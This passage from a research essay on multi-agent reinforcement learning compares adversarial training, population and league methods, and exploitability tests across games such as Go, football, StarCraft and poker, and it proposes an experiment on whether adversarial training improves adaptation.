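- the starting policy, because an adversary that starts from scratch may never win a game to learn from, as happened in Timbers and colleagues' chess experiment;
- the rule for selecting the final result. Rubin's 90% against ByteRL is the average of the last five evaluations, and the highest single evaluation was 97%.

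### A free-rider that training could deter

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, tested teams that try to share a resource fairly. Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step, one unit of the resource is available, and each agent either claims it or yields. A sole claimer gets the whole unit. If m ≥ 2 agents claim it, each gets (1 − c)/m, and the conflict destroys the remaining c. If nobody claims it, the unit goes to the agent that has collected the least.

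Some agents may be free-riders that try to collect as much as they can, and their number is hidden from the others. If the team always yields, a lone free-rider takes everything. Always claiming destroys a share c of every unit, even when there is no free-rider. A good team therefore has to yield when everyone is cooperating and contest the resource when someone isn't. An agent that contests a lone free-rider also gets (1 − c)/2 instead of nothing. All the agents observe how much each one has collected and how often it has claimed, so a frozen team can respond to a free-rider during play.

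To test a frozen team, Savcı put a new free-rider in it and trained this agent for 1,500 updates of 512 episodes each, rewarding it for the amount it collected. The exploitability ratio for a lone free-rider is

ρ = N × (free-rider's total) / (total for all agents),

where N is the number of agents. In a team of six, 1 is a fair share and 6 means that the free-rider took everything.

Savcı compared two ways of training the team. In the first, the team trained against a static adversary that always claimed. In the second, called league training, it trained for six rounds against a growing pool of free-riders, each of which had learned to exploit an earlier version of the team. The last column of the table comes from a second set of league-trained teams. For each of these teams, Savcı took the worse of two results, one with a trained free-rider and one with a script that claims at every step.

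| Share destroyed (c) | Static training, trained free-rider | League training, trained free-rider | League training, worse of trained free-rider and script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

League-trained teams did much better against trained free-riders than statically trained teams did. They also trained for more updates (7,200 compared with 3,000), but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. At the two lower values of c, teams that trained for 3,000 updates alongside four learning free-riders did about as well as the league-trained teams.

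The free-riders trained against league teams hardly claimed anything in the first 75 steps, then claimed about 65% of the time in the last 25, when the team had little time left to retaliate. Savcı concludes that the team deters free-riders that learn but isn't immune to free-riding. The script claims at every step whatever the team does, and at c = 0.9 it took about two thirds of everything the agents received. Testing with only trained free-riders would have made c = 0.9 look like the setting where the team was most robust, but with the script included it was the least robust.

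The trained free-rider could have learned to claim at every step, so its training fell far short of the highest possible ρ. It may still have done well by its own reward, which was the amount it collected, whereas ρ measures its share. With the trained free-rider at c = 0.9, the six agents received about 96 of the 100 units, and a ρ of 1.20 gives the free-rider about 19 of these. When the script claims at every step, any contest destroys 90% of the unit, so under the game's rules a ρ of 3.93 corresponds to only 9 to 14 units for the script. The other five agents would share 5 to 7 units, compared with about 77 with the trained free-rider. These figures are for a team with exactly the average ρ. The five teams tested may have varied widely, and one that never contested would have given the script all 100 units.

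The script therefore probably collected less than the trained free-rider while harming the team far more. An adversary rewarded for lowering the team's total, as in most frozen-team tests, would have had a strong incentive to claim at every step.

Savcı also varied the number of agents. A lone free-rider is harder to notice in a larger team. When the six-agent policy controlled teams of 24 without further training, ρ reached 8.8 at c = 0.9. Keeping the proportion of free-riders at one in six removed the problem. Groups of two or three trained free-riders gained less per member than a lone one. In a variant where the richest claimer wins the contest, a poor agent gains nothing by contesting, and the free-rider took nearly everything.

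SOTO, an older method for training fair teams, got a perfect ρ of 1.0 at every value of c. Its agents had learned to claim at every step, so nobody could take more than a fair share. They also destroyed 90% of the resource at c = 0.9 when there was no free-rider.

### Unexploitable play that never adapts

SOTO's agents get a perfect score by behaving the same way with everyone. Random play in rock-paper-scissors also stays the same whoever the opponent is. Nobody can exploit it, but it never takes advantage of an opponent who always plays rock.

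*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this lowers a player's score against 43 programs, most of them entries or practice opponents from programming competitions in the early 2000s. Each match lasts 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and winning a round scores one point. R-NaD is a learning algorithm that aims for unexploitable play. Greenberg, which won one of the competitions, predicts its opponent's next move from the history of the match.

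| Player | Average score against the 43 programs | Largest average loss to any of them |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Random | 0 | 9 |
| R-NaD | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 |
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |

The random player's loss of 9 is noise, since its true exploitability is zero. Greenberg's results show that a player can adapt and still be hard to beat, at least for these opponents, though a tailored opponent might do better. Across all 43 programs, the strongest opponent within the group won on average only about 75% as much as the best of several trained adversaries. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither the average score nor exploitability is enough alone, and suggest weighting the two according to the purpose of the evaluation.

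*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) treats the two properties in its title as separate requirements. It defines adaptability as low regret against several classes of opponent, and non-exploitability as giving opponents no incentive to use a strategy that holds the player below a fair reward.

The two can conflict because an opponent can mislead a player that learns. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, call this "being taught and exploited". They let a player adapt only in ways that leave it no more exploitable than before. For example, if a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the opponent always plays scissors, the player loses an average of ¼ of a point per round. By switching to ½, ¼ and ¼, the player gains ¼ instead. The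 most any opponent can win is ¼ per round either way, so an opponent who was only pretending to favour scissors gains nothing extra. Always playing rock would win a full point per round against scissors, but would lose a full point per round if the opponent switched to paper.

Poker experiments show the same trade-off. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared a nearly optimal player that never adapts with players that adjust to their opponents in Leduc poker. One adaptive player simply plays the best response to its current model of the opponent. Another uses the paper's own method, SafeAdapt, which limits how far the player can move from nearly optimal play over a session and returns it to that play when the opponent seems to have changed style. Gains and losses are relative to the player that never adapts.

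| Player | Gain against weak opponents | Result against its worst opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adapts | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Best response to its model | +0.110 | −0.185 | 0.156 |
| SafeAdapt | +0.072 | −0.013 | 0.026 |

The player that never adapts would rank first on exploitability alone, although it wins the least from weak opponents. The exploitability figures also cover only single hands, so they leave out what an opponent could gain by misleading the player over many hands. Hu and colleagues tested that separately with opponents that set up a false pattern and then changed it. SafeAdapt took about 12 hands to recover, while a player that only counted its opponent's past actions took about 42.

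### Three teams and two rankings

An invented example shows how the choice of test can decide which team looks best. Three frozen teams face opponents that each use one of three tactics. Team A does very well against two tactics and very badly against the third. Team B plays the same way against everyone and does moderately well. Team C works out which tactic it is facing and adjusts. The last column gives each team's win rate against an adversary that trained against it and may switch tactics during a match.

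| Team | Tactic 1 | Tactic 2 | Tactic 3 | Average | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

C ranks first by the average, but B ranks first in the adversarial test even though it never adapts. An adversary limited to one tactic could only hold C to 0.55, while one that changes tactics once C has adjusted can bring it down to 0.30. Switching gains nothing against B, because B doesn't respond to its opponents.

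Neither ranking measures adaptation itself, since a team that never changed its behaviour could have the same average as C.

Ranking C first makes sense for a public tournament in which the three tactics are equally common, opponents rarely meet the same team twice and all defeats matter equally. If the team is instead a group of robots guarding a warehouse, and an intruder can buy the same robots and practise against them for months, it makes sense to rank B first, because the owner cares about the win rate against that intruder and B's is twice as high as C's.

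Many uses fall between these two. Suppose a fraction λ of opponents are trained adversaries and the rest pick one of the three tactics at random. C then wins 0.70 − 0.40λ of its matches and B wins 0.60, so C is the better choice when fewer than a quarter of opponents are trained adversaries. A never comes first under these assumptions, but it would if there were no trained adversaries and tactic 3 were rare. If the other two tactics are equally common, A wins more often than C when tactic 3 appears in less than a quarter of matches.

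## Does training against adversaries make a team more adaptable?

When a trained adversary beats a team, the obvious remedy is to train the team against that adversary. The team may then learn to beat that adversary, become harder for newly trained adversaries to beat, or do better with unfamiliar co-players who aren't trying to exploit it.

A team can make one of these gains without the others. For example, Deng and colleagues' StarCraft teams often learned to beat new scripts by training on them, but mostly failed against scripts they hadn't trained on. A team could also make all three gains with one fixed way of playing, so none of them is online adaptation.

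### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues gave more training to two copies of the runner that kept falling over in front of an adversarial blocker lying on the ground. One copy trained only against this adversary. The other trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random before each race. Both learned to beat the adversary, whose share of wins fell from nearly 90% to around 10%.

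The copy that trained only against the adversary could no longer get past a normal blocker. The other copy lost 57% of its races to the normal blocker, about ten percentage points more than the original runner.

The group then froze the retrained runners and trained a new adversary against each. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, but they did it by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made the runner fall without touching it. Retraining seems to have removed one weakness and left another. The remaining weakness probably existed before retraining, because the new adversaries also beat the original runner.

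These runners therefore became resistant to the adversary they had trained against, but not to new ones. The experiment couldn't show whether they had improved against unfamiliar ordinary blockers, because the normal blocker was the runner's old training partner and no other trained blocker was available.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for attacks by agents that belong to neither side. Simple retraining was a poor defence, and the limited robustness it gave collapsed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

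### Defending Go programs

A Go program shouldn't have to give up any strength to become robust, because perfect play is also the best defence. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* examines several attempts to protect KataGo from the ring attack.

KataGo's developer made the first attempt. From December 2022, the developer started some of the program's self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions typical of the attack. A year later, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary, but a retrained adversary won 65% of its games. The developer then added positions from that adversary's games. By May 2024, its win rate against KataGo had fallen to 3%, but another retrained adversary won 75% of its games. KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move in all these matches against retrained adversaries. Training the last adversary, including the earlier adversaries it started from, took 9% as much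 computing power as training KataGo.

Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo without building a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones for nothing in a position where the rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play.

The researchers then ran their own defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it again. With a modest amount of search, each new version of KataGo could usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the adversary from the ninth round won 59% of its games against the final version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

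They also trained two adversaries that were not part of the nine rounds. One of these won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence. At 4,096 positions per move it won 4%, while the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. The defence therefore made the program somewhat more resistant to newly trained adversaries, but not enough to stop the strongest one.

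The final version also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended program it started from. Adversarial training may not explain all of this, because the researchers simplified the experiment by using only one set of rules and switching off several features of KataGo's normal training.

All the adversaries in the nine rounds built rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. An amateur can defend against every variation in the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, but KataGo had to learn the variations more or less one by one. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so covering every variation this way would take a great deal of computing power.

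Changing the type of neural network didn't remove the flaw either. The researchers suspect that self-play causes it, because a program that plays only against copies of itself has little incentive to explore positions that they all misjudge.

### Training against many opponents at once

If self-play is too narrow, training against a population of opponents might help. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simple version of this in a strictly competitive form of laser tag. Each agent trained against 20 to 80 opponents that differed only in their random seeds. The opponents and the agent took turns learning, opponents first, while the other side was frozen. Every agent and opponent trained for 25 million steps in total.

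A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to start beating an agent trained by self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating one trained with 80 opponents. The adversaries still won eventually. Training the second agent and its 80 opponents took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion. The adversary therefore needed at most about 1.5% as many steps as they did, compared with up to 60% as many as the self-play agent.

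The result also depends on how long the adversaries train. After about 20 million steps, the adversaries attacking self-play agents got worse on average, apparently because their training was unstable, while those attacking population-trained agents kept improving. An evaluator who looked only at the scores at 50 million steps would have concluded that self-play was more robust.

In a second game, training against two opponents gave as much protection as training against 16. Czempin and Gleave think this is because the game has only a few basic strategies. A football team might need far more opponents, especially if they differ only in random seed and many end up playing alike.

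### Policy-space response oracles

A more systematic way to build a population is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in their 2017 study of joint-policy correlation. It works as follows:

1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play every combination of policies and record the average scores in a table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture for each player, meaning how often the player should use each of its policies.
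4. For each player, train a new policy against the other players' mixtures. The other players' policies stay frozen and are drawn afresh for each episode.
5. Add the new policies to the population and return to step 2.

Step 4 is like a frozen-team test, except that the new policy has to do well against a mixture of policies instead of one. The rule for choosing the mixture matters a great deal. If each new policy responds only to the latest one, training on rock-paper-scissors cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Weighting all the policies equally, or using the equilibrium of the table, avoids this. Lanctot and colleagues also gave every policy a minimum weight so that new policies would not adjust too closely to a single equilibrium.

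For their experiments with laser tag and similar games, they used a faster approximation that trains ten levels of policies in parallel. They then paired agents from separate runs, as they had with agents that learned independently. The table gives the pair's combined reward.

| Game | Independent, own partner | Independent, new partner | Population, own partner | Population, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
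| Laser tag, small map | 30.4 | 20.0 | 28.2 | 26.6 |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.2 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 15.9 |
| Collecting apples | 147.3 | 146.9 | 139.7 | 138.7 |
| Finding a destination | 108.7 | 106.3 | 90.2 | 91.5 |

Population training cut the proportional loss with a new partner from 34.2% to 5.5% on the small map and from 71.7% to 15.0% on the largest map. Most of the improvement on the largest map came from the first few levels. The loss was 24.6% with three levels and 15.6% with five.

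Scores with new partners rose by a third on the small map and nearly tripled on the largest. The smaller percentage loss therefore came only partly from agents becoming worse with their own partners, where scores fell by about 7% on both maps. In the other two games, where agents had already depended little on their partners, population training lowered scores with their own partners and new ones. Agents that had to find a destination scored 14% lower with new partners than independent learners did.

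This is evidence of better play with unfamiliar co-players, at least in laser tag. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from facing adversaries, because PSRO also trains each agent with more varied co-players. Lanctot and colleagues did not test the laser-tag agents against newly trained adversaries.

### League training in football

PSRO can also train teams if each new policy is a whole team, but training each one from scratch is slow. Self-play is faster but can trap a team in a strategy that no member can improve alone, like the pair in the earlier example that always plays scissors. *Fictitious Cross-Play* constructs a game with such a trap and proves that, for a broad class of self-play methods starting from random policies, the chance of reaching the unbeatable strategy shrinks exponentially as the team grows.

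Fictitious cross-play is a form of league training in which a main team trains alongside a growing set of counter-teams that try to exploit it. The main team plays a fifth of its games against itself. In the rest, it plays frozen earlier versions of itself and frozen counter-teams, and it plays most often against the opponents that beat it most. Each new counter-team trains against frozen versions of the main team, mostly ones of about its own strength, so that it can learn from each game. The main team keeps learning from one round to the next, but each new counter-team starts from scratch.

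The researchers tested this in a grid battle between teams of three. The team trained by self-play stayed at the edge of the map and waited for the enemy. Three members attacking together could win, but one attacking alone would quickly die, so no member had a reason to leave the edge. The team trained by fictitious cross-play learned to wait for a good moment and then attack together.

This team's exploitability, measured with newly trained adversaries, was 10.6, compared with 28.7 for self-play and 21.2 for a method that also used past versions but no counter-teams. Its Elo rating, a measure of strength in matches between teams, was 1,832, compared with 782 to 1,627 for the six rival methods. In this experiment, a league with exploiters improved both resistance to new adversaries and general strength against other teams, although the averages come from only three training runs.

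In eleven-a-side Google Research Football, the team won more than 94% of its matches against both the hardest built-in opponent and Tikick, a team that learned mainly by imitation. It had never trained against the built-in opponents, yet its goal difference against the medium and hard ones was about as good as that of policies trained specifically to beat them. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked seven algorithms on the built-in opponent, and the best won about 60% of its eleven-a-side matches. These results are only loosely comparable, because the amount of training and the opponent's difficulty may have differed.

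The football results are strong evidence that the team generalises to new opponents. They don't show whether the team is hard to exploit, because the researchers considered the full game too complex to estimate exploitability. The members always played with the teammates they had trained with, so the results don't test adaptation to new teammates either.

### ROMANCE and attackers inside the team

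ROMANCE, the method introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), applies a similar idea to faults within a team. It trains StarCraft teams against an attacker that can take over a member for one step and make it perform the action that the member's own network rates worst. The attacker can do this only four to eight times per battle, depending on the map, so it must learn when to attack and which member to choose.

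The method keeps an archive of attackers. In each round, it picks several, favouring those that do the most damage, and trains them further, also rewarding them for differing from one another. A new attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from the most similar one already there. Otherwise, the method keeps one of the two at random. When the archive is full, the method removes the oldest attacker. The team then trains against the selected attackers.

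Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with ordinary QMIX training and with training against random attacks, one learned attacker (RARL), and a population of attackers with no special mechanism for variety (RAP). These are the average win rates over six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New ROMANCE attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary QMIX | 95% | 75% | 32% |
| Random attacks | 96% | 76% | 53% |
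| One attacker (RARL) | 87% | 69% | 58% |
| Several attackers (RAP) | 94% | 80% | 70% |
| ROMANCE | 96% | 83% | 83% |

The attackers in the last column came from extra runs of ROMANCE, so no team had trained against them. The ROMANCE team resisted these attackers by far the best, with no loss in average win rate in normal battles. It also did better when attacks became more frequent. On one map, the teams had trained with eight attacks per battle. With 14 attacks, the ordinary team won 3% of battles, the RAP team 14% and the ROMANCE team 42%.

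The battles without attacks measure how much performance a team loses in exchange for robustness. They don't test how it plays with unfamiliar co-players, because the enemy was still StarCraft's built-in opponent and the teammates were still those from training.

### When caution gets in the way of teamwork

Training with a single attacker made teams worse both in normal battles and under random attacks. Yuan and colleagues think a team prepared for the worst case coordinates too pessimistically. Unstable training may also have contributed, since RARL's results on one map varied enormously between runs.

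Phan and colleagues' RADAR showed a similar trade-off between worst-case performance and scores with unfamiliar cooperative partners. A loss of ordinary strength is a shortcoming of the training method in Go, but some loss may be unavoidable in a team, because trusting a teammate is right if the teammate is friendly and wrong if it is hostile.

Suppose a footballer makes ten attacks with the same partner. Passing to a friendly partner always leads to a goal, passing to a hostile one never does, and going alone succeeds 60% of the time. If more than 40% of its training partners are hostile, a player without a memory learns to go alone, because passing would succeed less than 60% of the time. It then scores six goals on average with any partner, even though passing to a friendly one would bring ten.

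A player with a memory can pass once and go alone from then on if the partner wastes the ball. This brings ten goals with a friendly partner and an average of 5.4 with a hostile one, so over all training partners it averages

10 − 4.6f.

This is better than always going alone when f is below about 87%. If half the partners are hostile, training should therefore make the player without a memory cautious and the player with a memory adaptive. If 90% are hostile, both should learn never to pass. Training against adversaries can encourage or discourage adaptation, depending on whether the policy has a memory and how often it also trains with friendly partners.

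The BATPAL results are consistent with this. BATPAL teams did no worse than ordinary teams when nobody attacked, and their resistance to an unseen attack depended heavily on their running estimate of which teammate was compromised.

Lanctot and colleagues also found a trade-off in Leduc poker. Their population-trained policies won more from fixed opponents than a rival method's policies did, but in the two-player game the rival's policies eventually became less exploitable. They suggest that the population-trained policies recognise a weak opponent's flaws and respond during the game. This would be online adaptation, but higher winnings alone aren't enough to show that it happened.

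### Adversaries from the same procedure

Yuan and colleagues describe ROMANCE's new attackers as outside what any of the teams had trained on. That is less true of the ROMANCE teams, because they had trained against attackers made in the same way. A team could learn to withstand the kinds of attack this procedure tends to produce and still be vulnerable to others.

The results don't show how large this advantage is. ROMANCE led RAP by 13 points against ROMANCE's attackers but by only three under random attacks. The advantage could explain that drop, but ROMANCE's lead over ordinary training also shrank, from 51 points to nine, so random attacks may just be milder and leave less room for differences. Testing both methods against RAP's attackers, and against attackers from a third method, would help to measure the advantage.

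The same problem affects the reduction in joint-policy correlation. Suppose a training procedure always teaches guard 1 to take the left door and guard 2 the right. Guards from separate runs will work together perfectly, but they may fail with a guard from another laboratory. Pairing the population-trained agents with the independent learners would have been a harder test.

Czempin and Gleave's defence relies on a new adversary resembling some member of the training population. They expect this resemblance because the new adversary learns in a similar way, and they trained both with PPO. An adversary that learned by a different method might find a weakness sooner. In Savcı's *Learning to Contest*, even a simple script did more damage than trained adversaries.

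Adversaries from the same procedure are still useful, because a defeat by one is convincing evidence of a flaw. KataGo still lost to ring attacks after nine rounds of training against them. A human expert also carried out several of the attacks on the defended programs, which shows that the flaws weren't specific to one attacking program.

### An experiment to settle the question

The L2E experiments come closest to testing whether adversarial training improves adaptation, but they cover only two-player contests and adjustment by further training.

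A test for teams could use five-a-side football. Researchers would train three groups of ten teams, all using the same kind of network with memory. The first group would learn by self-play alone. The second would train with opponents and teammates that are trained to exploit it, and the third with varied opponents and teammates that are competent but not trained to exploit it.

All three groups should use the same total computing power, including what is used to train the other players. If finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, as it did in Go, only about 5% of the total would go to training the team itself, while the self-play teams could use all of theirs to learn football.

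The researchers would then freeze every team and run four tests:

- normal matches with the team's usual teammates and opponents, to measure any loss of ordinary skill;
- newly trained adversaries, both opponents and hostile teammates, from at least two methods that no group used in training, with the same budget against every team;
- held-out opponents and teammates from another laboratory, with each score compared to the best score anyone has achieved with that co-player;
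- series of ten matches with the same co-player, in which the team keeps its memory, followed by matches in which it has the memory of a different co-player.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) shows how to separate how much a defence itself lowers performance from the effect of an attack. Its tests with a humanoid robot include trials with only the defence, only the attack, and neither. But it has just one training run per robot platform, so much of the outcome could be due to chance. If an experiment had ten teams per group, and win rates varied between teams with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so only differences of roughly nine points or more would be convincing.

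If the adversarially trained teams did better only against new adversaries, the training would have made them more robust. If they also scored higher than the teams with varied training when playing with the held-out co-players, they would generalise better too. The results would show that they adapt better during play only if their scores rose more over the ten matches and fell more when they received the wrong memory.
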